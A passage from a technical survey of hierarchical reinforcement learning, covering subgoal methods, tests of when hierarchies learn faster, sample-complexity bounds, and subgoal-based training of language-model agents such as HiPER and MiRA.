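CHER adds the two returns after each attempt and also passes the gradient of the worker's return back through the subgoal to the manager's network. The manager can therefore learn that a slightly shorter or differently aimed movement would increase the worker's return.

Kreidieh and colleagues ran CHER ten times on each task. In one task, a traffic simulation, automated vehicles had to reduce stop-and-go waves on a single-lane highway. The comparison system in the table had the same two levels, but with $\lambda$ set to 0. The margins are as Kreidieh and colleagues reported them.

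| Task | CHER | Same hierarchy with $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 4.10 ± 0.18 | 3.04 ± 0.54 |
| Single-lane highway | 4,546 ± 431 | 3,852 ± 200 |

CHER improved the return by about 35% in Ant Gather and 18% on the highway, although it learned more slowly at first in both. It needed about half as many steps as HIRO to complete the football task. In Ant Maze, it offered little advantage for the easiest target. For harder targets, it learned several hundred thousand steps sooner than the system with $\lambda = 0$ and about as fast as HIRO.

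These results depend on choosing a suitable weight. Kreidieh and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.02 across tasks. In Ant Gather, small weights improved the worker's reward without much effect on task return, moderate weights improved both, and large weights slowed or stopped learning.

They also found that the worker's policy changed less between updates with CHER, which may partly explain CHER's advantage. Their bound on non-stationarity doesn't prove this, since it applies to any worker that changes slowly and doesn't include $\lambda$. Adding CHER's objective to HAC improved HAC in Ant Gather, but CHER alone still did better.

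### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods focus more on what the current worker can do. *S3* argues that hindsight makes the worker appear stable without addressing the cause of non-stationarity. Its manager learns to predict where the worker will end up and earns an extra reward for subgoals with predictable results. As with the termination critic, a predictable result can still be useless, so the manager also needs the task reward.

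*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) uses failures and partial successes to identify which subgoals the worker can reach. The agent plans over a graph of subgoals and penalizes a connection when the worker fails to follow it. The paper reports higher success rates and more efficient learning than existing hierarchical and goal-conditioned methods on a range of long tasks.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2025) has the manager generate varied subgoals with a diffusion model, which produces them by gradually removing noise. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, estimates how uncertain the manager is about these subgoals. The paper reports faster learning and better performance than earlier hierarchical methods on robot-control tasks.

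The amount of refinement a subgoal needs can also vary. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the final goal and repeatedly replaces it with a closer target until the worker should be able to reach it. For example, if the goal is 40 steps away and the worker is reliable for eight, halving the distance each time gives targets 20, 10 and then 5 steps away. A method that chooses only one midpoint would stop at 20, which is still too far. This system learns from recorded data, so it addresses unreachable subgoals more directly than it addresses a worker that changes while collecting new experience.

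### Diagnosing problems in joint training

A designer can check for outdated experience by returning a simulated robot to some stored states and giving the current worker the original subgoals. If the robot ends up somewhere different than it did before, the manager's records are misleading. Plotting task return, subgoal success and subgoal distance separately helps identify the other problems in the table.

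| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The manager avoids subgoals that the worker can now reach | Old records describe a weaker worker | Relabel the manager's records, which helped HIRO most on Ant Push and Ant Fall |
| The manager gives high values to subgoals that the worker never reaches | It has no evidence about distant subgoals | Add subgoal tests, as in HAC, or HRAC's distance penalty, which worked better than a negative reward |
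| Subgoals become very close together | The manager pays for misses caused by exploration noise | Turn off the worker's noise during subgoal tests, which worked much better in HAC |
| Neither level sees a success in a goal-reaching task | Reward comes only on arrival | Add hindsight goals, as HAC does at every level |
| The worker improves quickly, then levels off | It is practising random subgoals that the manager doesn't need | Stop relabelling the worker's records with random subgoals, since HIRO did better without this |
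| A frozen worker fails in later parts of the task | Pre-training did not cover the movements it needs there | Keep training both levels, which worked better for HIRO on the harder navigation tasks |
| Subgoal success is high, but task return stops improving | The manager gives too much weight to the worker's reward | Reduce $\lambda$, since moderate values worked best for CHER in Ant Gather |

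## Testing whether the hierarchy learns faster

HIRO solved simulated-ant tasks on which a flat version of the same agent made almost no progress. This result doesn't show which part of the hierarchy helped, or whether a simpler flat agent could get the same benefit. Researchers have proposed three main reasons a hierarchy might learn faster, and each needs a different test.

| Source of speed | How it might work | How to test it separately |
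|---|---|---|
| Exploration | An agent that heads for a doorway for ten steps covers more ground than one that wanders | Give a flat agent the hierarchy's experience, or a similar way of exploring |
| Credit assignment | Value passes back over ten steps in one update | Train both agents on the same experience, and let the flat agent look several steps ahead |
| Reuse | A skill learned in one place works in others | Freeze the skills, train on new tasks, and count the cost of learning the skills |

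### Options that slow exploration

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) reports an early test in a four-room grid much like Sutton and colleagues'. The agent started in the upper-left room, and the goal was near the lower-right corner. The agent had four options, one for each doorway. It could start any of them from anywhere, and each already followed the best route to its doorway. Over 50 runs, this agent learned more slowly than one using flat Q-learning.

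As with the doorway options that Machado and colleagues tested, random choices kept taking the agent back to a doorway, which in this case was at least five moves from the goal. If only one sequence of five moves leads to the goal, an agent choosing at random among four moves picks that sequence on average once in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ attempts. Adding four options to its choices reduces this to once in $8^5 = 32{,}768$.

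The same options helped when Jong and colleagues restricted them. An agent that received them only after 20 episodes then improved rapidly, because it had already learned roughly which states were valuable. An agent that had them from the start, but could not use them in the goal's room, also beat flat Q-learning. That restriction requires knowing which room contains the goal.

Sutton and colleagues had found that hallway options sped up early learning, even when the agent could also make single moves. The results may differ because their agent had only two options in each room, so a random choice was less likely to undo its progress.

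Jong and colleagues also questioned how earlier researchers had measured the benefit of discovered subgoals. These researchers typically let an agent learn for a while, identified a subgoal, and trained an option for it by experience replay (learning again from stored experience). Jong and colleagues compared an agent that received four doorway options this way with a flat agent that replayed its experience four times, so that both made the same number of updates. The two agents improved equally, so some of the gains credited to subgoals may have come from replay.

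In another experiment, all value estimates started high, which encourages an agent to try every action. Options then made no difference to the speed of learning, even when one led straight to the goal. The agent still had to try every other choice in every state often enough to learn that it was worse.

Options can avoid this work if they replace single moves instead of adding to them. In another test, with ordinary starting values, the agent could use only options outside the goal's room and only single moves inside it. After its first choice, it made decisions in fewer than 30 of the grid's 104 cells, and it learned very quickly. But Jong and colleagues ask how an agent could discover that it can skip most of three rooms without first exploring them, since that exploration would use up the steps that skipping them is meant to save.

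### Separating exploration from training

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study of modern systems. Two of their four tasks, Ant Maze and Ant Push, came from HIRO's earlier tests. In the other two, the ant pushes a small block to a target, once with a maze and once without. HIRO, a version of HIRO with hindsight goals, and a system based on options all performed well. Flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

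A manager's choices differ from ordinary actions in that they last several steps and have a clearer meaning, such as "walk two metres east" instead of a set of forces on the joints. Either difference might make it easier to learn from experience or to collect useful experience. Nachum and colleagues tested these four possibilities and concluded:

| Feature of the manager's choices | Effect on learning from experience | Effect on exploration |
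|---|---|---|
| They last several steps | Helps, but a flat agent can get the same benefit from multi-step returns | Helps |
| They have a clearer meaning | Negligible | Helps |

A multi-step return lets a flat agent update a value from several rewards at once. With three steps, the target is

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \gamma^3 V(s_{t+3})$$

If a reward is 40 steps away, its value can reach the start in 14 updates instead of 40. The agent still chooses a new action at every step.

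The researchers first varied how long HIRO's choices lasted, separately for training and for collecting experience. Both lengths were normally ten steps. In training, any length above one step was enough, but a length of one did badly on Ant Maze and Ant Push. In collecting experience, longer choices tended to help on three of the four tasks. But even a manager that chose a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, while flat agents did not, so the length of the choices could not explain all of HIRO's advantage over flat agents.

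They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. With three-step returns, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. A flat agent with multi-step returns but only its own experience made almost no progress. HIRO's advantage therefore came mainly from the experience it collected.

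Finally, Nachum and colleagues tried to get similar experience without a manager. Both of their methods used three-step returns:

- Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach random goals. Every few steps, it picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.
- Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

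Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchies on every task except pushing a block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble matched them on every task except Ant Push. Changing policy at every step was almost always worse than keeping the same policy for several steps.

These agents are flat only in the sense that no policy sets goals for another. Explore & Exploit still has a policy much like HIRO's worker, and its random goals are map positions, the same useful coordinates the researchers gave HIRO. The result is good evidence that a learned manager was unnecessary on most of these tasks, but not that an ordinary single-policy agent would have been enough. HIRO and both alternatives also did worse when the researchers merged each agent's separate policy networks into one network with several outputs.

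Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks and designs they tested. They ran each agent five times, kept each manager's choice in place for a fixed number of steps, and did not test whether skills carried over to new tasks. They also say that tasks with rarer rewards may need other kinds of exploration.

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares how hierarchical and flat agents pass reward back to earlier choices, after removing any advantage from exploration, generalisation or transfer. The hierarchical agents still did better on a range of tasks. Hierarchical credit assignment can therefore help on its own, even if multi-step returns replaced most of its benefit on the ant tasks.

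### What theory proves

Proofs can show when a hierarchy needs less experience, but they usually assume a good hierarchy is already given. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, assume a fixed set of options given in advance. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with always following the best policy.

Their example is a square grid with $d$ cells on each side. Each option moves in one direction for a random number of steps up to $m$, and can stop after any of them. On a large grid, the ratio of the regret bound with options to the bound with single moves is at most about

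$$\left(1+\frac{2m^2}{d}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}$$

A ratio below 1 favours options. As options get longer, the square root shrinks because the agent makes fewer decisions, but the other factor grows because it becomes harder to stop in a particular cell. With $d = 400$, options of up to 10 steps give a ratio of 0.64, while options of up to 40 steps give 1.99.

In Fruit and Lazaric's experiments, the measured regret followed the same pattern. Moderately long options reduced it, and very long ones made learning slower than with single moves. If every option moved exactly $m$ steps, even a neighbouring cell could be hard to reach, and no value of $m$ met their condition for an improvement. They also assume that the options still allow the best policy, that there are no more options than single actions, and that no option can run forever. Without a time limit on options, their regret bound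 eventually becomes worse with options than with single actions, though they don't know whether this is a weakness of options or a limitation of the proof.

In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) study environments with repeated parts. In a building with many identical rooms, for example, an agent can learn how one room works and apply that knowledge to the others. Wen and colleagues prove a regret bound for a method that exploits this repetition, under assumptions they call reasonable. The method doesn't learn a hierarchical policy, so the gain comes from recognising that the rooms are alike.

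Managers and workers that learn together are harder to analyse. Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a minimum number of training episodes that any such agent must need in the worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the minimum is

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\max\Big(|S_l|\,|A_h|\,|A|\,H_l^2,\;\; |S_h|\,|A_h|\,H_h^2\Big)$$

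compared with $|S||A|H^2/\epsilon^2$ for a flat agent. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\epsilon$ the loss of reward the designer will accept. The subscript $l$ refers to the worker and $h$ to the manager, so $|A_h|$ is the number of subgoals. In words, the worker has to learn every action for every subgoal in its own small state space, the manager has to learn every subgoal in its own state space, and the harder of these two problems sets the minimum.

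Suppose a maze has 100 rooms of 25 cells, with four moves in each cell and four exits from each room. An episode lasts 200 steps, enough for 20 subgoals of ten steps each.

| Learner | Calculation | Minimum, before dividing by $\epsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | $2{,}500 \times 4 \times 200^2$ | 400,000,000 |
| Worker | $25 \times 4 \times 4 \times 10^2$ | 40,000 |
| Manager | $100 \times 4 \times 20^2$ | 160,000 |

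The hierarchy's minimum is 2,500 times smaller, so a saving is possible but not guaranteed, because an actual algorithm may need far more than the minimum. The calculation also assumes that someone has already divided the maze into rooms and chosen the exits as subgoals.

An upper bound is more useful here because it gives an amount of experience that is enough. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) proves one for an algorithm that trains both levels at once. When rewards are sparse, this bound is smaller than the bound for a comparable flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of rooms, which is 100 in this example. When rewards are frequent, the hierarchy's bound is smaller only if the square of the worker's time limit is less than the number of rooms. The time limit in the example is 10, and $10^2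 = 100$, so the hierarchy's bound is not smaller.

Jonsson and colleagues assume that all rooms work the same way. They also need the worker's reward to be closely linked to the manager's results, so a worker that earns almost the maximum pseudo-reward must end up in almost the same places as the best worker and collect almost the same task reward.

A small loss in pseudo-reward can easily hide a large change in where the worker leaves the manager. Suppose a subtask gives a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching one door and 0.99 for reaching another. A worker that always chooses the second door loses only 0.01, but it leaves the manager in a completely different place. In all the examples the researchers know of that meet their conditions, each sub-policy ends in a single state with certainty.

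They tested the hierarchical algorithm in simple mazes with rooms of nine cells. The number of episodes it needed to guarantee a good policy grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at $11 \times 11$ rooms. Each algorithm's guarantee is relative to the best policy of its own kind, so the hierarchical algorithm may finish sooner with a worse policy. Its standard is close to recursive optimality.

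Other proofs establish only that learning eventually succeeds. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) treats the manager's problem as one that changes with the worker's policy. According to Carvalho's article for AIhub (2024), the paper shows that the manager's problem changes smoothly and settles down as the worker learns, and that Q-learning then converges to the correct solution at every level. This result addresses the concern that non-stationarity might prevent learning altogether, but it doesn't show how fast the hierarchy learns or compare it with a flat agent.

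Whether a hierarchy helps may also depend on the problem. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) studies problems with predictable moves and rare rewards, and finds that skills help less when solutions are less compressible. For example, a few skills can shorten every route through a building if the routes all repeat "cross the room, go through the door", but there is little to reuse if the routes have no common parts.

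### Learning from recorded data

In offline learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience, so exploration cannot explain an advantage. This makes HIQL, an offline method, a useful test of the 2019 conclusion. HIQL learns one value function and uses it to train both its manager and its worker. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports that HIQL outperformed earlier offline goal-reaching methods and attributes this to clearer learning signals.

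A simple calculation shows how the signals could become clearer. Suppose the value of a state is minus the number of steps to the goal, and each estimate of that value is typically off by about 5%.

| Decision | Values to compare | Difference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent, 100 steps from the goal | −99 for a good step, −101 for a bad one | 2 | About 5 |
| Manager, with subgoals 25 steps away | −75 for a good subgoal, −125 for a bad one | 50 | About 4 to 6 |
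| Worker, 25 steps from its subgoal | −24 for a good step, −26 for a bad one | 2 | About 1.25 |

The flat agent often can't distinguish a good step from a bad one because the error in the value estimates is larger than the difference in value between the two steps. Both levels of the hierarchy usually can, using the same value function and the same data.

The advantage depends on the task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared HIQL with flat methods in *OGBench*, a set of offline goal-reaching tasks. HIQL performed well in mazes where a robot has to walk a long way, but flat methods beat it on some tasks where a robot arm moved cubes or solved button puzzles.

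In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park and colleagues (2025) trained offline methods on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, but many still stopped improving well before they solved the tasks. They attributed this to the long chain of decisions between an action and its goal. Several ways of shortening that chain helped, including multi-step returns and hierarchical policies, which their method, SHARSA, combines.

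A flat policy may be able to learn from subgoals without using them when it acts. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) trains a single policy to reach distant goals, partly by having it copy what a policy would do to reach nearer subgoals. For example, a policy for reaching the far side of a building can copy the movements that lead to the next door. The trained policy acts without a manager. The method matched or beat leading offline methods, including hierarchical ones, across a range of walking and object-moving tasks.

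A longer time scale also doesn't guarantee that a hierarchy needs less data. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that the data a manager needs is proportional to the number of options times $1/(1-\gamma^n)^3$, where each option lasts $n$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from single steps to ten-step options reduces the second factor from 1,000,000 to about 1,100. But if four moves are available at each step and the manager needs an option for every possible sequence of ten moves, it needs $4^{10}$, or about a million, options. The extra options then increase the data needed by far more than the longer time scale reduces it.

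Exploration was the main benefit of hierarchy in the 2019 experiments on four ant tasks, but the offline results show that it cannot be the only benefit in general, because HIQL gains an advantage without exploring. The other 2019 conclusion, that flat agents can get much of the benefit by looking several steps ahead or by learning from subgoals during training, has held up better.

### A fair comparison

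Designers can use these results to choose baselines for a hierarchy. An ordinary flat agent is a weak baseline because it lacks several things that a hierarchy may get indirectly. Each of the following agents has one of them.

| Comparison | What it means if this agent does as well as the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Flat agent with multi-step returns | Faster credit assignment is enough to explain the gain |
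| Flat agent with an exploration bonus | Better exploration is enough, with no need for subgoals |
| Flat agent that also trains on the hierarchy's experience | The hierarchy helps by collecting better data |
| The same hierarchy with random subgoals | Committing to a subgoal helps, but choosing it well adds little |
| Flat agent with as many replay updates | The hierarchy gained from extra training on the same data |

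Another useful baseline is a flat agent with both multi-step returns and an exploration bonus, because in the ant tasks neither longer returns nor good experience was enough alone. The random-subgoal test should keep the number of subgoals, their typical distance and the time limit the same. Şimşek and Barto similarly compared bottleneck options with an equal number of options for random states.

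All the agents need the same information. If the hierarchy's subgoals use the robot's true coordinates, the flat agent should observe those coordinates too, and an exploration bonus should be able to use them. The designer should spend the same effort tuning each agent and use enough runs to see how much the results vary. The designer should also report final task reward as well as learning speed, because a hierarchy that learns quickly and then levels off may be a poor choice for a long training run.

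The comparison should count all the experience that any part of the system uses, including random exploration to build a map, pre-training of skills, practice tasks, and tests of subgoal sets that the designer later discarded. Systems such as HIRO learn their subgoals during the task itself, so their learning curves already include most of this experience. The comparison should also report computing time separately, because MODAC, for example, took almost twice as long to train as a flat agent.

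### When discovery pays for itself

Suppose finding the subgoals and training the sub-policies takes 2 million steps, and each new task then takes 0.6 million steps with the hierarchy and 1 million with a flat agent. The hierarchy saves 0.4 million steps per task, so its savings equal the initial 2 million steps after $2 / 0.4 = 5$ tasks.

| Tasks learned | Hierarchy, including discovery | Flat agent |
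|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million steps | 1 million steps |
| 5 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 6 | 5.6 million | 6 million |
| 10 | 8 million | 10 million |

In general, if discovery costs $C$ steps and each task takes $F$ steps with a flat agent and $L$ with the hierarchy, the break-even number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{C}{F-L}$$

A graph that leaves out the steps used to discover subgoals would show the hierarchy learning each task in 40% fewer steps than a learner without it. With those steps included, a designer with only one task would need 2.6 times as many steps with the hierarchy as without it.

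The result depends on the choice of flat agent. If multi-step returns reduce the flat agent's training from 1 million to 0.7 million steps per task, the hierarchy saves only 0.1 million steps per task and needs 20 tasks to break even. If a better flat agent needs only 0.6 million, the hierarchy saves no steps and never breaks even.

The old subgoals also have to suit the new tasks. Suppose they suit half of the tasks, and the hierarchy saves 0.4 million steps on each of those. On the other half, the options slow learning, as they did in Jong and colleagues' grid, and add 0.2 million steps per task. The average saving is then 0.1 million steps per task, so the hierarchy again needs 20 tasks to break even instead of five.

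## Training language-model agents with subgoals

A language model can act as an agent by reading a description of its situation and writing its next action in words, such as "take cup 1 from countertop 2". Reinforcement learning can train it like any other policy. A household task can take up to 50 actions and give a reward only at the end, so the agent has the same problem of rare, late reward as a robot in a maze. But the model already contains a lot of information about how people do such tasks, so it can write plausible subgoals before earning any reward.

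Subgoals expressed as sentences are easy to write but hard to check. HIRO's worker can compute its distance from a target position at every step, but there is no such distance for "review the list of active to-do items", so the designer needs another way to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Designers usually use a second language model, or ask the same one a separate question. Matching fixed phrases takes less computation but is fragile, and it kept Hounwanou and colleagues' agent stuck on its first subgoal.

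One network can also act as both manager and worker. If a language model writes its subgoal before its action, the action depends on the subgoal, because the model chooses each word based on the words before it. Training then requires determining whether a bad result came from the subgoal or the action, even though the same network produced both.

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that writes its own subgoals. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, which rewards a web-browsing agent for progress through milestones that a larger model writes. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) separates writing subgoals from acting on them, so that only the level that acts learns from reward.

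| System | Who writes the subgoals | Who judges completion | What the reward pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | The agent | No checker; the agent decides when to move on | Task success, minus small penalties |
| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Task success, plus a bonus for estimated progress |
| Multi² | A planner that imitates recorded subgoals | The training algorithm includes a test but does not define it | Each action's reward, with no separate payment for a finished subgoal |

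### HiPER: keep or switch, then act

At every turn, HiPER's model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a subgoal, then one of the actions the environment allows. It copies the previous subgoal word for word after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. The model is instructed to choose a subgoal that takes a few actions to achieve, rather than the whole task or a single action.

The probability of a complete turn is therefore

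$$\pi(q_t\mid s_t,o_{t-1})\;\pi(o_t\mid s_t)^{q_t}\;\pi(a_t\mid s_t,o_t)$$

where $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $o_t$ is the subgoal and $a_t$ is the action. The exponent removes the middle term when the agent keeps its subgoal, since it then has nothing to choose. In the language of options, the subgoal is the option and SWITCH ends it, but the agent can write any subgoal it likes instead of choosing from a fixed list.

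An action lasts one turn, while a subgoal may last ten, so Peng and colleagues estimate a separate advantage for each, using two value functions. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the return the agent expects when it is about to write a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the return it expects while pursuing subgoal $o$.

For a subgoal that lasts $k$ turns and collects discounted reward $\tilde r$, the basic estimate is

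$$\tilde r+\gamma^k V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+k})-V^{\text{high}}(s_t)$$

Suppose the agent pursues the subgoal "find a cup" for three turns and earns no reward. If $V^{\text{high}}$ is 4 when the agent writes this subgoal and 7 when it writes the next one, the gain from the subgoal, without discounting, is 7 − 4 = 3.

For actions, HiPER compares values from one turn to the next. If $V^{\text{low}}$ is 4.5, 4 and 6 at the three turns, the changes are −0.5, +2 and +1. The last change is from 6 to 7, the value of the state where the agent will write a new subgoal. HiPER also adds later changes to each estimate, giving less weight to more distant ones. For actions, it stops adding changes at the end of the subgoal, so anything that happens after the agent finds the cup affects these estimates only through the value of 7.

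Let $\Delta_t$ be the value of writing a new subgoal now minus the value of continuing with the old one, and let $\beta_t$ be the current probability of SWITCH. The advantage of SWITCH is $(1-\beta_t)\Delta_t$, and the advantage of KEEP is $-\beta_t\Delta_t$. If a new subgoal is worth 6, the old one is worth 5, and the agent switches 20% of the time, then SWITCH has an advantage of 0.8 and KEEP has one of −0.2, so training makes switching more likely. $\Delta_t$ is option-critic's termination advantage with the sign reversed.

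Peng and colleagues prove that these estimates give the correct gradient on average if the value functions are exact and every later change gets full weight. Under the same conditions, the estimates for actions vary no more than those of a flat method. In practice, the agent has to learn its value functions and gives later changes less weight, so the proof doesn't show how much the method helps.

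### What accounts for HiPER's results

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. GRPO, one of the flat methods in the comparison, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, without a value function. GiGPO also compares actions taken in the same state across different attempts. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

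| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

The GiGPO results and the WebShop results for PPO and GRPO come from the GiGPO paper. HiPER's lead on WebShop with the smaller model is uncertain because the margin of error is 9 points. Its advantage on ALFWorld is clearer, especially in tasks with several parts. When the smaller model had to find two objects and put both away, HiPER succeeded in 91.3% of attempts, GiGPO in 76.4% and PPO in 56.1%. With the larger model, HiPER passed 80% overall success after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

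Some of this gain comes from the output format alone. The flat methods normally had the model reason about its situation and then act. Peng and colleagues retrained them to write KEEP or SWITCH, a subgoal and an action, without HiPER's separate advantages:

| Method, ALFWorld, 1.5B | Reason, then act | Subgoal format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
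| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

The subgoal format made the untrained model perform worse, but after training it accounted for about half of the 27-point gap between PPO and HiPER. GRPO did not benefit from the format.

The other half is hard to attribute to the separate advantages, because HiPER also subtracts a small amount of reward every time the agent writes KEEP, and the flat methods don't. Without this penalty, HiPER's success rate on ALFWorld was 76.6%, lower than PPO's 81.3% with the same output format. A penalty of 0.1 raised it to 90.9%, and 0.3 gave the best result, 95.3%. A fair test of the separate advantages would give PPO the same penalty.

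Peng and colleagues penalize the agent for each turn it keeps its current subgoal, because it might otherwise commit to one subgoal for a whole episode. Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost instead penalizes switching, because their options kept shrinking to single steps. At Peng and colleagues' penalty of 0.3 per turn, an agent that keeps its subgoals for 40 turns loses 12, ignoring discounting, which is more than the 10 it earns for completing the task. The agent could avoid the penalty by writing SWITCH every turn and repeating the same subgoal, but Peng and colleagues report that it switched more often early in training and then settled into subgoals that lasted several turns.

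HiPER never rewards the agent for completing a subgoal, so the subgoal's wording need not match what the agent does. In one example, the agent wrote the subgoal "find and cool a cup", searched three countertops, and switched to a new subgoal as soon as it had picked up the cup, before cooling it. A checker would have marked the first subgoal incomplete, although the agent was making good progress and went straight to the fridge.

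The method also depends on good value estimates. When Peng and colleagues paired the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a value network of 0.5 billion parameters, overall success fell to 87.5%, and success on the two-object tasks fell from 91.3% to 39.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model, paired with a smaller value network of 1.5 billion parameters, still succeeded in 96.1% of tasks.

### MiRA: a bonus for milestones

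In MiRA, the agent earns reward for progress through subgoals. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind train it to use websites such as online shops, maps and the code-hosting service GitLab. Given the task "check out my todos on GitLab, review them and open the first item", Gemini 2.5 Pro might write four subgoals: log in, go to the to-do list, review it, and open the first item. Gemini also judges which subgoals the agent has completed, while a separate language model judges whether the agent completed the whole task.

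Before using the milestones for training, Wang and colleagues tested how well they tracked success. Of the runs that completed every milestone, 79% also completed the task. But only 60% of successful runs completed every milestone, which means many found another route. The share of milestones completed was a better guide to success. When a successful run was compared with a failed one, the successful run had the higher share about 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore use this share to measure progress and don't require the agent to complete every milestone.

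A milestone is still a rare event, so they fill in the steps between milestones. If a task has $K$ milestones, and the agent completes milestone $j$ at step $t_j$, its progress at a later step $t$ before the next milestone is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{K}\left(j+\frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right)$$

If an agent completes three milestones at steps 2, 4 and 6, its progress at step 3 is 0.5. For the last milestone, Wang and colleagues use the end of the run instead of the step where the agent completed it. If the run ends at step 9, progress at step 7 is about 0.87. This leaves some reward for the final steps, such as confirming the result and exiting.

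A network learns to predict this progress from the current page, the past actions and the task. Its prediction $P$ adds a bonus to the task reward:

$$r'_t=r_t+\alpha\left[P(s_{t+1},g)-P(s_t,g)\right]$$

where $g$ is the task and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent gains when its predicted progress rises and loses when it falls.

The bonus resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because predicted progress need not be zero when a run ends. A failed run therefore keeps the bonus it has accumulated. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no discounting. A cautious approach that always completes three of four milestones but never the task earns $0.5\times0.75=0.375$. A shortcut that completes the task 20% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns $0.2\times(1+0.5)=0.3$ on average. The shortcut has the higher expected task reward, but adding the bonus gives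 the cautious approach the higher total.

Wang and colleagues argue that the milestones don't divert the agent from its task. One network estimates task success without counting the bonus, and the progress network gets its labels from successful runs. But the policy learns from the combined reward. They acknowledge that learned shaping rewards of this kind give up the guarantee, and they suggest that future work gradually withdraw the bonus.

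They trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, in six rounds. After each round, the agent's failures helped generate harder tasks for the next. The model started at about 31% after learning to imitate demonstrations. The table shows approximate final success rates on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks:

| Version | Success after six rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43% |
| Advantages from one-step estimates only | 37% |
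| No progress bonus | 35% |
| Training rule that can only make recorded actions more likely | 33% |

Without the bonus, the improvement was about two-thirds smaller. The one-step version fell to about 25% in the early rounds because its value estimates were still poor. The full system also uses each run's actual return, which limits the damage from bad estimates.

WebRL, a method that uses task success without milestones, reached 35.1% with the same model, or 58 successes on 165 tasks compared with MiRA's 71. DigiRL, another flat method, did better than MiRA on map tasks, and WebRL with a different open model did better on the shopping site. Wang and colleagues also report that MiRA beat GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, but these older models had no comparable training on the sites.

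Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus can't help an agent that never reaches the first milestone, because that agent has only the task reward to learn from.

Subgoals can also help without any training. In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its own milestones and checked at each step which ones it had achieved, whether it had finished the current one, and what remained. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. This improvement needed extra computation during the task, whereas MiRA is meant to train the same behavior into the model.

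### Multi²: imitation for the planner, reward for the executor

Park and Kwon train planning and acting separately. Both roles use the same underlying language model, but each has its own small set of adjustable weights. The planner learns to imitate subgoals from a dataset. The executor receives one of these subgoals and learns which actions to take through reinforcement learning, first from recorded experience and later from its own attempts.

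In Multi², the executor's value estimates depend on the subgoal, so the same action can be good for one subgoal and bad for another. But the executor's reward depends only on the states and the action, with no separate term for completing the subgoal, so Multi² doesn't use reward hiding.

When the executor learns from its own attempts, each action gets the weight

$$w_t=\exp\left(\frac{A(o_t,a_t;g)}{\alpha}\right)$$

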